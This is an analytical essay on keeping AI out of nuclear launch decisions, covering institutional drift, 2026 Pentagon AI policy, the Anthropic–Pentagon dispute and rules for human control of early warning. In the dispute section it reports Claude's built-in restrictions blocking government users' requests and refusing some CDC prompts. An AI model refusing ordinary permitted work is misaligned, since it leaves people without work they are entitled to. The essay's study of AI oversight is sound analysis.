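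Engineers can also put a simpler program in charge of a trained model, an approach known as run-time assurance. The simpler program monitors the model's output and switches to a conventional backup if the output leaves a safe range. For example, if a model steering a drone commands a descent below 100 meters, the backup takes over and makes the drone climb. Engineers can then certify the simpler program and the backup without understanding everything the model might do.

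### A launch decision has no agreed safe state

Run-time assurance works only if somebody can define the safe range of outputs. No such range exists for a model that estimates the chance of a nuclear attack. An estimate of 90 percent might be absurd or correct, and a simple program can't determine which from the number alone.

Power plants have the same advantage on a larger scale. When a reactor's protection system cannot confirm that conditions are safe, it shuts the reactor down, which costs money but rarely hurts anyone. The mistake in the Triton attack was harmless for the same reason. Nuclear warning systems have no equally safe response to missing data. Ignoring a radar that has stopped reporting might mean missing the attack that destroyed it, while treating its silence as evidence of an attack, as Perimeter partly did, could lead to retaliation for an attack that never happened.

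Whether a safe state exists depends on a country's nuclear strategy, which engineers don't choose. Not launching could be the safe state for a country with missiles on submarines, because it could wait, lose nothing if the warning was false, and still retaliate if it was true. But a government that fears losing its land-based missiles or its chain of command will not accept waiting as a default, and the "always" half of the always/never requirement also counts against waiting.

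Aircraft are a closer comparison than reactors in this respect because a plane can't stop in midair. Aviation engineers have to keep critical functions working correctly throughout the flight, which may be why their rules focus so heavily on the tools used beforehand.

A reactor's protection system needs only a few readings from its own sensors, so engineers can block nearly everything coming in from outside. But a president deciding whether an attack is real needs information from satellites, radars, intelligence agencies and advisers, which a send-only link would block. The techniques fit the steps after the decision much better, because a launch order is short and has a fixed format, and crews can authenticate it without any outside information.

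## Why do boundaries shift without anyone deciding to move them?

Staff at the Hatch nuclear plant knew that data could flow both ways between their networks, but they hadn't fixed this by the time the reactor shut down. Accident researchers know of many similar cases of *drift*, in which a rule stays the same on paper while practice moves away from it in small steps that each seem reasonable. They have explained drift in several ways.

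### Four explanations

The engineer Jens Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, pictured work as moving within a space bounded by bankruptcy, overwork, and accidents. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and workers find easier methods to reduce their workload. Both pressures push work toward accidents. Backup safeguards can hide this movement, because when people skip one of three checks, the other two usually prevent harm.

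Rasmussen's example was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The sailor who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the captain had no indicator on the bridge to show they were open. Different people had made decisions about the ship's design, the harbor, the schedule and the crew's duties, and none of them could easily see how much of the safety margin the others had already used up. The model predicts that drift will speed up when budgets or deadlines tighten, and continue until an accident or a near miss.

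In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examines the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which killed seven astronauts in 1986. She describes how hot gas damaged the rubber rings that sealed the booster rockets' joints, although the design was supposed to prevent such damage. Engineers first saw the damage in 1981, analyzed it and concluded that there was enough margin to keep flying. More damage followed on later flights, and each safe return made it look more normal. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. The managers had mostly followed the rules, so her explanation implies that the paperwork can be complete even as the definition of "acceptable" keeps expanding.

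Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) describes how two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. The helicopters were transmitting the wrong identification code for the zone they were in, and the crew of the radar plane responsible for controlling the area did not warn the fighter pilots. Units had gradually adapted the written procedures to their own work, which Snook calls practical drift. This caused little trouble while they worked separately, but when they suddenly had to coordinate, each unit assumed the others were following the written rules.

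The fourth explanation, function creep, concerns the tool more than the people. In *The Concept of Function Creep*, the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops (2021) uses the term for a change that transforms a data system's purpose so imperceptibly that people don't get to contest it properly. A common example is Eurodac, a database of asylum seekers' fingerprints that the European Union started in 2003 to work out which country should handle each claim. Since 2015, police have been able to search it in serious criminal cases. Lawmakers approved this openly, but because the fingerprints had already been collected, the new use took little extra work and the old limit looked wasteful.

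### Why "none" is easier to keep than "some"

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling asked why armies kept some limits even in total war. Neither side in Europe used poison gas on the battlefield in the Second World War, for example. Enemies can share a rule of "no gas" without discussing it, but a rule of "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom, and each side would probably answer them in its own favor. Schelling thought the same was true of nuclear weapons. A very small one might do no more damage than a large conventional bomb, but the line between none and one is much easier to recognize than a line between small and large.

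"No machine may order a launch" draws a clear line. No equivalent rule exists for the steps before a launch order, because computers have filtered warning data since the 1950s and the only remaining limits are on how much they do. As their role grows, there is no obvious place to stop. If a trained model may remove duplicate radar tracks, it seems reasonable to let it rank the rest, and if officers never get to the bottom of the ranking, it seems reasonable to hide the lowest-ranked tracks.

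Schelling, however, was writing about enemies who could hardly communicate. A government can write a detailed rule for its own staff and punish people who break it, and limits of degree can last under those conditions. Many countries have kept a legal limit on drivers' blood alcohol for decades, but police can measure blood alcohol. No government publishes a measure of how much of a warning assessment comes from AI, and it isn't clear what the unit would be.

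### The Pentagon's orders of 2026

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that made speed a goal in itself. GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the strategy concludes "speed wins" and tells the department to measure and manage "adoption rates". Basumallik and colleagues quote its judgment that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people intend. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) reports that the strategy also created seven leading projects and told the department's components to make their data available for AI.

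President Trump extended this approach to the intelligence agencies on June 5. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay" and gives the agencies 120 days to change their purchasing processes so they can quickly adopt new models from several companies.

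The Pentagon could already distribute such models through GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025 and gives staff across the department access to commercial AI. An analyst can use the same tool to tidy up an email and to summarize reports on Russian missile exercises. If that summary ends up in a briefing for STRATCOM, STRATCOM staff may assume that a person read all the reports. This example is hypothetical, but Snook described the same kind of mistaken assumption.

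These orders create the conditions in which Rasmussen would expect drift. A manager with an adoption target can count new users much more easily than the checks people have stopped doing. The formal checks are also slower. Basumallik and colleagues note that Congress gave the Pentagon until June 2027 to write a standard framework for assessing its AI models and until January 2028 to assess the major ones. That is about 15 months after the deadline for faster purchasing. "Major" means at least 500 users a year, so a specialized tool for a few dozen missile-warning officers might not qualify.

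There is a reasonable case for speed because slow adoption has its own dangers. The military missed an analyst's note about the school in Minab partly because its systems were unconnected. The June memorandum also requires AI to be tested, reliable and controllable. Senior officials signed both orders and gave their reasons, so neither order is itself an example of drift. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the June memorandum as a decisive move from caution first to speed first. Drift would happen later, through the many small decisions staff make to carry out the orders.

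### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The January strategy also required every Pentagon contract for AI services to allow "any lawful use". This brought to a head a disagreement with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed public account. The Pentagon had used a special version of Claude since March 2025, under terms that allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

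On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and told military contractors to stop doing business with it.

The Pentagon's main argument is that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should choose how the military uses its tools, within the law. It fears that a supplier could withhold a tool during an operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported that Michael had asked about hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues more generally that a company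 may criticize the government or decline its business, but that a supplier of critical technology creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026), the company called the published account of the missile conversation "patently false" and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defense. It also said it had never objected to a particular military operation and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

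The two sides were closer on the uses themselves than their argument suggests. The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons. Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he shared Anthropic's "red lines". Much of the fight was about whether a private company could write these limits into a contract.

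The courts have split over the government's treatment of Anthropic. On August 27, the district court ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. But on September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a supply chain risk designation made under a separate law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk and noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

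On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supports a rehearing, Vincent reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026). On November 20, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed several rulings that favored the executive branch.

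### Can a supplier's terms hold a boundary?

Anthropic's terms could not have kept Claude out of nuclear advice, because neither of the two limits mentioned it. Even if a contract did prohibit "use in nuclear decision support", the supplier would have no good way to know when the military broke it. The district court found that Anthropic's limits were purely contractual. The company could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter the model or shut it down once the military had installed it.

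The prompt often wouldn't show what the model's output was for, either. A request to summarize 40 reports on Russian troop movements looks the same whether the summary is for a training course or for the officer who briefs the president. A supplier could train its model to refuse anything that might be related to nuclear weapons, but the model would then refuse a lot of legitimate work. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a milder version of this problem in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. A refusal during a crisis could be dangerous, so the Pentagon's worry about built-in restrictions is fair.

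The customer can also change suppliers. Officials told the Washington Post, whose story the Inquirer carried, that the other leading companies had accepted "all lawful purposes" for unclassified work. By September, the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified AI work off Claude (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The work continued with other companies' models, so one company's terms can limit its own product but can't keep AI out of a function. The June memorandum also orders agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system their missions depend on, which leaves suppliers even less room to impose limits.

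The terms did force senior officials to argue in public about a limit that staff might otherwise have eroded quietly. The dispute also showed Pentagon leaders how much they relied on one product. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, reports that they had a "whoa moment" when they realized how indispensable Anthropic had become. Their surprise suggests that nobody had decided on that overall level of dependence, which fits function creep quite well. Removing the model took a presidential order and months of work because, as Scientific American explains, staff had to remove each integration separately.

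### Limits that have lasted

Drift is not inevitable. In the 1980s, Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied American aircraft carriers, where young crews with constant turnover land jets on a moving deck. Their article *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) is a founding text of research on organizations that do dangerous work with surprisingly few serious accidents. The crews watched each other's work, trained continuously and let even junior sailors stop a landing if they saw a problem.

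The US Navy's SUBSAFE program is a better example of a limit that lasted. The Navy started it after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson reports that the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat in the 48 years before the program began. It has lost only one since, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which the program had not certified.

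SUBSAFE deliberately covers only the parts that keep water out and let a submarine recover from flooding. Staff must provide objective evidence that the work meets the requirements. A manager under pressure to finish on time cannot approve an exception alone, because a separate technical authority decides which options are acceptable. Auditors check the work, and annual training reminds everyone of the *Thresher*. Each of these measures counters one of the causes of drift. For example, a manager who has to ask someone else for an exception can't quietly make it routine.

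This would be easier to copy for the launch decision than for the upstream functions, which are broader. Carrier crews also learn quickly because they get immediate feedback from thousands of landings, whereas warning officers handle plenty of routine sensor readings but no real attacks. Scott Sagan, who studied nuclear accidents, doubted that organizations would learn this well when politics and secrecy discourage them from admitting mistakes. That criticism applies strongly to nuclear command, though SUBSAFE shows that a military organization can keep a strict limit for more than 60 years.

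### Telling drift from revision

Sometimes a government should move a boundary. If a good filter reduced the number of false alarms that officers endorse, a rule against it could make the country less safe. Drift can also improve on a bad rule, because the people who do the work may know more than the people who wrote the rule. But when a boundary drifts, nobody has compared the benefits with the risks, and the president may still believe that the old rule applies.

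To tell revision from drift, a researcher would need dated records of the written rule, the software's settings and what staff did. Suppose a rule says that an officer must see every radar track, but the software now hides 30 percent of them. If someone with the authority to change the rule did so first and gave reasons, the change is revision. If the rule still requires officers to see every track, the change is drift. If the software changed first and the rule followed, officials have ratified drift. Their approval is then weaker evidence that the change was wise, because staff already depended on the new settings.

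Interviews would help distinguish drift from open revision too, since people should roughly agree on what the rule is and when it changed if it was revised openly, but will probably give different answers if it drifted. The records could also help show which explanation fits best.

| Explanation | What a researcher would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Cost and workload pressure (Rasmussen) | Shortcuts increase after staff cuts or new speed targets |
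| Normalization of deviance (Vaughan) | Signed risk assessments accept a little more after each success |
| Practical drift (Snook) | Units work differently, and each thinks the others follow the written rule |
| Function creep (Koops) | New groups use data or software that an office acquired for something else |

The June 2026 memorandum made one change that is hard to classify. It rescinds NSM-25, the Biden administration's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI, "and associated guidance", without mentioning nuclear weapons. NSM-25 came with a framework that prohibited, among other uses, using AI to remove a human from the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions. That prohibition applied the broad promise of the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review specifically to AI.

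On paper, the president himself openly made this change. But the public text gives no reason for dropping the nuclear clause and doesn't show that anyone considered it separately. The Pentagon said in February that its policy was still to have a human in the loop "on all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons", which covers the decision but not the work that informs it. The June memorandum also called for a classified annex and a new policy on AI in national security systems, and either could restore the clause. The drafting records would show whether officials meant to drop the word "informing" or didn't notice it.

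## Where could the line be drawn?

A government that wanted to restore the word "informing" would first have to decide what it covers. It could ban AI only from the final act of ordering a launch, or from a list of functions. It could keep all AI output out of the decision. Or it could accept any technology that keeps the risk of an accidental launch below an agreed level.

A hypothetical case shows how differently these rules work. A warning officer's screen lists 40 heat sources that satellites have detected in the past hour. The old software lists them by time. A new AI tool ranks them by how closely they resemble a missile launch, with the closest match at the top. The tool deletes nothing and can't contact anybody, but the officer has two minutes, usually enough to get through about ten entries.

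### The final act

The simplest rule is that no machine may order a launch. It allows the ranking tool, and it would also allow a tool that wrote the president's entire briefing. But it would prohibit the most frightening possibility, a fully automatic version of Perimeter, and commanders would give up very little because they could keep every other tool they want.

Requiring a human in the loop doesn't address the steps that lead up to the decision. NTI (2025), a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, reports a concern among its science advisers that a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient". In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) found that governments broadly agree that people must control nuclear decisions, but haven't clearly defined which actions must stay in human hands.

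### Meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" is an attempt to save the final-act rule. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where the campaign group Article 36 used it to distinguish real control from just pressing a button when told to. It sets a standard for human control without changing where the line is drawn, so a government could add it to a ban on automated launch or apply it to any earlier step that a person has to approve.

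Amoroso and colleagues extend the standard to decision support. They say people must be able to judge whether the AI has read the data correctly, form a considered view of its advice, foresee the likely effects of acting on it, and filter out what they don't trust. They want a person there to catch failures, be accountable, and act as a moral agent. An officer who can't check a ranking can't catch its mistakes, even if the officer can still be blamed for it.

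The ranking tool might meet this standard on a quiet day, when the officer has an hour to open the raw readings behind all 40 scores. The same software would fail if the officer had only two minutes. Meaningful control depends on the situation as much as the machine, so a government can't approve a tool once and assume that officers will still have that control in a crisis.

Amoroso and colleagues recommend interfaces that slow people down at high-stakes moments, clear responsibilities along the chain of command, and training in "reflective skepticism". The training looks useful. Slowing people down is harder to reconcile with a ten-minute deadline, although a 20-second pause before an officer endorses an attack warning might be a good use of the time.

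Governments also disagree about the phrase. Su and colleagues report that in talks about conventional weapons, Russia has called any notion of "meaningful" control inappropriate, Britain says that human involvement will vary with the circumstances, and the United States prefers to talk about human judgment. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards, which seems more promising than further debate over the word "meaningful".

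### A list of functions

A government could instead list the functions that AI may not perform. Including "situation monitoring", one of the five American command functions, would ban the ranking tool and nearly all other AI in early warning, but a list limited to target selection and launch would allow the tool.

Lists are easy to read and train people on, but they can miss systems that feed into the listed ones. Shanahan notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and that even the fullest official descriptions leave out a "staggering number" of other networks and sensors that feed them or could. If a missile defense office ran the ranking tool and sent the results to NORAD, a list of nuclear command systems wouldn't cover the tool. A list of tasks, such as "ranking possible launches for anyone who assesses an attack", would work better.

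An international list would be even harder. Su and colleagues point out that in China the term NC3 refers mainly to software for technical command systems, while the American term covers everything from situational awareness to force management. China and the United States could therefore sign the same list but exclude AI from different systems.

The European Union's AI Act shows what happens when lawmakers try to write such a list carefully. The Act doesn't apply to military systems, and it mostly regulates the listed uses instead of banning them. It names sensitive uses of AI in eight areas, such as policing and border control, and treats AI for those uses as "high-risk", which brings extra requirements. But Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing" the outcome of a decision. To qualify, the system must do at least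 one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing a finished human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- perform a task that prepares for an assessment

A system that profiles people can't use the exemption at all.

A manufacturer might describe the ranking tool as preparatory, since a person still assesses every event. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would reject similar arguments in civilian cases. Under the guidelines, scoring or ranking information, or labeling it "useful" or "less useful", isn't a narrow procedural task because it is likely to affect the assessment that follows. A tool also isn't preparatory if it produces a specific recommendation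 or an evaluation of the case. Adding a human reviewer isn't enough to qualify a tool for the exemption.

The guidelines' border control example fits the missile case well. An AI system may scan visa documents, sort them into fixed folders and mark exact duplicates, but it may not rank them in a way that evaluates them, hide any, or suggest how credible they are. By the same logic, a warning tool could convert data formats, group heat sources by satellite and merge identical reports, but the scores would bring it under the stricter rules.

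A company could try to evade the rules by splitting the ranking tool into three programs that each look harmless. The Commission's guidelines treat the programs as one system if their combined output materially influences an individual decision, and apply the same principle to AI agents that work together.

This list is much better than any in the nuclear pledges, but each provider still decides for itself whether its system qualifies. It must document its reasons and register the system. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but kept the four conditions, according to the consolidated text from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026). The amendment also added a useful principle elsewhere in Article 6. An AI system now counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, even if it is only there for user assistance or convenience. The requirements for stand-alone high-risk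 systems will apply from December 2, 2027, under the text that the European Parliament (2026) adopted in June. The guidelines came out as a draft in May, and Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

### Keeping AI output away from the decision

A stricter rule would bar any AI output from reaching the decision, whatever the tool is called and wherever it runs. Computer scientists worked out precise versions of this idea decades ago for other purposes.

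In *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), Kenneth Biba gave every user, program and file an integrity level based on how far others can trust it. Under his strict policy, no user or program may read data from a lower level or write data to a higher one. Suppose the officer and the warning display have a high level and the AI model has a low one. The model can't put its ranking on the display, because that would be writing to a higher level. The officer can't read the ranking on another screen either, because that would be reading from a lower level. The model may still read the warning data and produce, for example, statistics for the maintenance office.

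Biba also described a more lenient policy, in which people may read less trusted data but their level then drops to match. Under this policy, an officer who looked at the ranking could no longer write the official assessment, so a colleague who hadn't looked would have to write it. A warning center could try this by having one officer use the tool and another work without it.

Ordinary computers use part of the model. By default, Microsoft Windows stops a low-integrity program, such as part of a web browser, from changing more trusted files, but trusted programs can still read what the browser has saved. This limit on changes would stop an AI tool from tampering with the warning software, but it wouldn't stop people from believing the tool's output.

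Most organizations can't follow the full policy because they constantly need untrusted data. David Clark and David Wilson's *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987) therefore relies on certified procedures that either turn untrusted input into trusted data or reject it. In a warning center, the human in the loop does this job. The officer's approval turns an AI score into an official assessment, which is reasonable only if the officer has checked the score.

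Biba's rules control the routes that data may take. In *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer instead defined *noninterference*. One group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group can see. This definition also covers routes that nobody thought of. An AI program that slowed down a shared computer and so delayed the warning display would be interfering, even if it never sent the display any data.

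Applied to a decision, the rule looks like this:

D(a, x) = D(a′, x), for all a, a′ and x

Here D is the decision, a and a′ are any two outputs the AI might produce, and x is everything else the decision-maker knows. For every x, replacing a with a′ must not change the decision.

Useful advice can't pass this test. If the equation holds, the decision depends on x alone, so the officer would make the same choice even if the AI produced nonsense. An AI that improves even one decision therefore breaks the rule, because in that case good advice and nonsense lead to different choices. For example, suppose the tool correctly puts a glint of sunlight at the bottom of the list, and the officer leaves it alone. If the glint had been at the top, the officer would have called the commander, so the tool helped by influencing the decision, which breaks the rule.

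A tool that leads to the same decision sooner seems to be an exception. Whether it passes depends on whether D includes the time of the decision as well as its content. For nuclear warning, D should include the time, because a few minutes can determine which options the president still has.

The equation also has a loophole in x. If an intelligence agency used a language model to write a report that counts as part of "everything else", the decision could satisfy the rule and still depend heavily on AI. To close the loophole, someone would have to trace every input back to its source.

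Strict noninterference is achievable for some machines. In *seL4*, Toby Murray and colleagues (2013) proved a version of it for the core of a small operating system. The proof was possible because they had every line of the system's code. Nobody can write a similar proof about a general, because nobody has a complete description of how a general makes decisions.

The information rule therefore bans the ranking tool, along with the AI-written summary and the missile defense label that a list would miss. It also gives up every benefit of AI advice, including a good filter that would have reduced the number of false alarms officers endorse. A government might still think the rule is worth that loss, but it should know that it is making this tradeoff.

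### How much influence does a tool have?

A less drastic approach is to measure the AI's influence and set a limit. During exercises, researchers could replace the AI's output, keep everything else the same, and count how often the decision changes. If the officer's decision changed in 30 of 200 runs, for example, the tool's influence would be 15 percent. Strict noninterference would require that the decision not change in any possible run, tested or not.

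The result depends on what the researchers put in place of the real ranking.

| Replacement | What a changed decision shows |
|---|---|
| The old list, in order of time | How much officers depend on having the tool |
| Another model's ranking | How much depends on which supplier won the contract |
| A ranking with the real threat at the bottom | How much harm a fault or a hacker could do |

Officers would also remember a scenario they had just seen, so researchers would have to give the two versions to different officers, who sometimes disagree anyway. If pairs of officers given the *same* ranking reached different decisions in 8 percent of runs, about half of the 15 percent would be ordinary human variation. With only 200 runs, the true figure behind the 15 percent could easily be anywhere from 10 to 20 percent.

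A low score doesn't prove the tool is unimportant. When the satellites, the radars and the AI all agree, removing the AI changes nothing. Suppose 170 of the 200 scenarios were clear and 30 were ambiguous, and removing the AI changed four decisions in the clear ones and 26 in the ambiguous ones. The overall influence is still 15 percent, but it is about 2 percent in the clear cases and 87 percent in the ambiguous ones. A real crisis would probably look more like the ambiguous cases.

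Agreement can also be falsely reassuring. If two AI tools make the same mistake, replacing either one may have no effect, because the other still supports the wrong answer. Each would get a low score even if together they determined the outcome. Researchers would have to replace both at once to detect this.

A high score also doesn't prove that the tool is dangerous. In 27 of the 30 changed cases, officers without the ranking might have endorsed a false alarm that officers with it correctly rejected. The tool would then be influential because it helped officers make better decisions. Since the people who design an exercise know the right answer, they can and should report how many changes were improvements. But they can't tell from an exercise how officers would behave if they believed the missiles were real.

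### When a score counts as a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has ruled on a civilian version of this problem. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data. It gave her credit score and a general outline of its method, but kept the details secret and said its clients made the actual decisions.

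EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based *solely* on automated processing. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, the German credit agency that produced the score, had argued that a score is not a decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

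The judges worried that if the score were only a preparatory act, a company could avoid the law by leaving the last step to someone else. The customer would also be unable to get an explanation, because the agency would say it hadn't decided anything and the lender generally wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

A president could be in the same position as the customer in the SCHUFA case. The officer who passes on the alert may not know why the tool ranked it first, and the contractor who might know isn't on the emergency call. If officers almost always acted on the top entry and ignored the rest, then under the reasoning in that case the ranking itself would count as the decision, no matter who signed the assessment. A ban on automated decisions would then cover the ranking without having to list the functions it applies to.

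It would also make the boundary depend on officers' habits. A tool that was lawful when officers were suspicious of it could become unlawful months later because they had learned to trust it. That is awkward for a lawyer, but it accounts for a real change that a one-time approval would miss.

"Almost all cases" is a weaker test than replacement, though. Banks might refuse most people with low scores because their other records are bad too, in which case a different score wouldn't have helped. To find out, someone would have to change only the score in each file.

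The court has since strengthened the ruling. In a 2025 case about the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet Austria, it held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula isn't enough. But the underlying law may weaken. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes that would move away from the general ban on fully automated decisions, according to both AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees in Brussels, and the digital rights group EDRi (2026). The EU governments' Council produced a compromise text in June 2026 that, according to the law firm Noerr, differs substantially from the Commission's. The Commission's proposal is about when automated decisions are allowed, so the court's broad view of what counts as a decision might survive it.

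### A tolerated level of risk

Saltini and Pan would base the line on how likely the whole system is to cause an accidental launch, rather than on where AI is used. They model this on the regulation of nuclear power. In 1986, the NRC, the US regulator, set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. This kind of rule sets the result and lets the company choose the method. The NRC compares it to requiring a skydiver's parachute to open above 5,000 feet, whether a rip cord or an automatic device opens it.

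For nuclear weapons, Saltini and Pan suggest an example limit of one accidental launch in 10,000,000 years. Engineers would estimate the risk with an event tree. They start with something that goes wrong, such as an AI tool reporting a threat that doesn't exist, then estimate the chance that each safeguard fails to stop it, and multiply. The table does this for the ranking tool, using only invented numbers.

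| Step | Careful officers, separate sensors | Trusting officers | Shared AI layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool ranks a harmless event first | Once a year | Once a year | Once a year |
| The second sensor repeats the false alarm | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Officers endorse it | 1 in 20 | 12 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| The president orders a launch | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 |
| Accidental launches | 1 in 10,000,000 years | 1 in about 830,000 years | 1 in 100,000 years |

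In the first column, the tool is exactly at the limit, leaving no allowance for any other cause of an accident. It is 12 times over the limit if officers come to trust it, and 100 times over if one AI layer processes the data from both sensors. The final-act rule treats all three arrangements the same.

A threshold is attractive because it would allow a tool that makes the country safer and exclude one that doesn't, and it would apply just as well to a 46-cent chip. Saltini argued for thresholds on AI integration in a separate 2025 paper, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* similarly proposes that US defense agencies create a way to assess the risks.

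Nobody knows these probabilities. Engineers can test a sensor thousands of times, but there is no sound way to estimate a figure like "1 in 500" for a president. The historical record is too short to help much. No country has launched a nuclear weapon by accident in the 81 years since 1945. If the risk had been constant, that record would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about one accidental launch every 27 years, and the proposed limit is some 370,000 times stricter than that.

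Saltini and Pan admit that these methods handle human and organizational failures poorly, and they note that the NRC kept its requirement for layers of safeguards for such reasons. They also accept that countries may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, but they think trying would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. That is a fair criticism of such promises. But if nobody can estimate the risk, a government can't use the threshold to decide whether to install the ranking tool, whereas it could use a cruder rule.

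A limit on accidental launches also doesn't restrict missed attacks. A tool that put every event at the bottom of the list would score very well on this measure, so governments would insist on a second limit for missed attacks.

### Comparing the rules

| Rule | The ranking tool | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI in the final act | Allowed | Machines that launch on their own | All upstream influence | Almost none |
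| The same, with meaningful human control | Allowed if the officer has the time and evidence to check it | Rubber-stamping | Errors that a conscientious officer can't detect | Time, staff and training |
| No AI in listed functions | Depends on the list | Named uses | Neighboring systems and new uses | Constant revision |
| No AI output reaches the decision | Banned | Every route, if people can trace the inputs | Nothing in theory; in practice, AI hidden in other inputs | All useful AI advice |
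| A limit on measured influence | Allowed below the limit | Growing dependence | Rare cases that exercises leave out | Frequent exercises; good tools may exceed the limit |
| A limit on accident risk | Allowed if the estimate is low enough | Combinations of faults, with or without AI | Missed attacks, unless they have their own limit | Estimates that nobody can check well |

None of these rules is enough alone, but a government can apply different rules in different places. The final-act rule suits the launch order, where a clear ban on AI is possible and AI advice has little to add. For early warning, the strict information rule is too demanding if it covers the whole decision, but much less so if it covers a single display. Let C be what one screen shows. The rule C(a, x) = C(a′, x) then means that no AI output may change that screen. Engineers can design a screen to meet that requirement,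 but they can't do the same for a president's judgment.

The officer could use the ranking on one screen and compare it with readings on the other that no AI had processed. This would require extra equipment and somebody to watch it, and it would conflict with the Pentagon's wish to merge everything into one picture. An officer in a hurry might also ignore the second screen. But the separate readings would give the officer a basis for meaningful human control, as the direct sensor data did in November 1979.

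## How can a boundary be kept and checked?

If a warning center sets up a second screen without AI, somebody has to keep AI out of it for decades. A radar manufacturer could ship an update that contains a trained model, or a manager could move the officer who watches the screen to other work. Six measures could help, and each blocks a different way AI can influence the decision.

### An inventory

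An inventory would list every trained model whose output can reach the people who assess an attack, plan strikes or advise the president. It would not block any of these outputs by itself, but it would reveal hidden inputs, such as an AI-generated label in a shared database.

Isabelle Williams argues in NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) that governments need to better understand where and how they use AI across their nuclear forces and the systems that support them.

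In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office examined the lists of AI uses that 20 civilian federal agencies had compiled and found incomplete or inaccurate entries in 15 of them. A nuclear inventory would be harder to compile because it would cover secret systems run by many offices. A spy who obtained it would also learn which models to attack.

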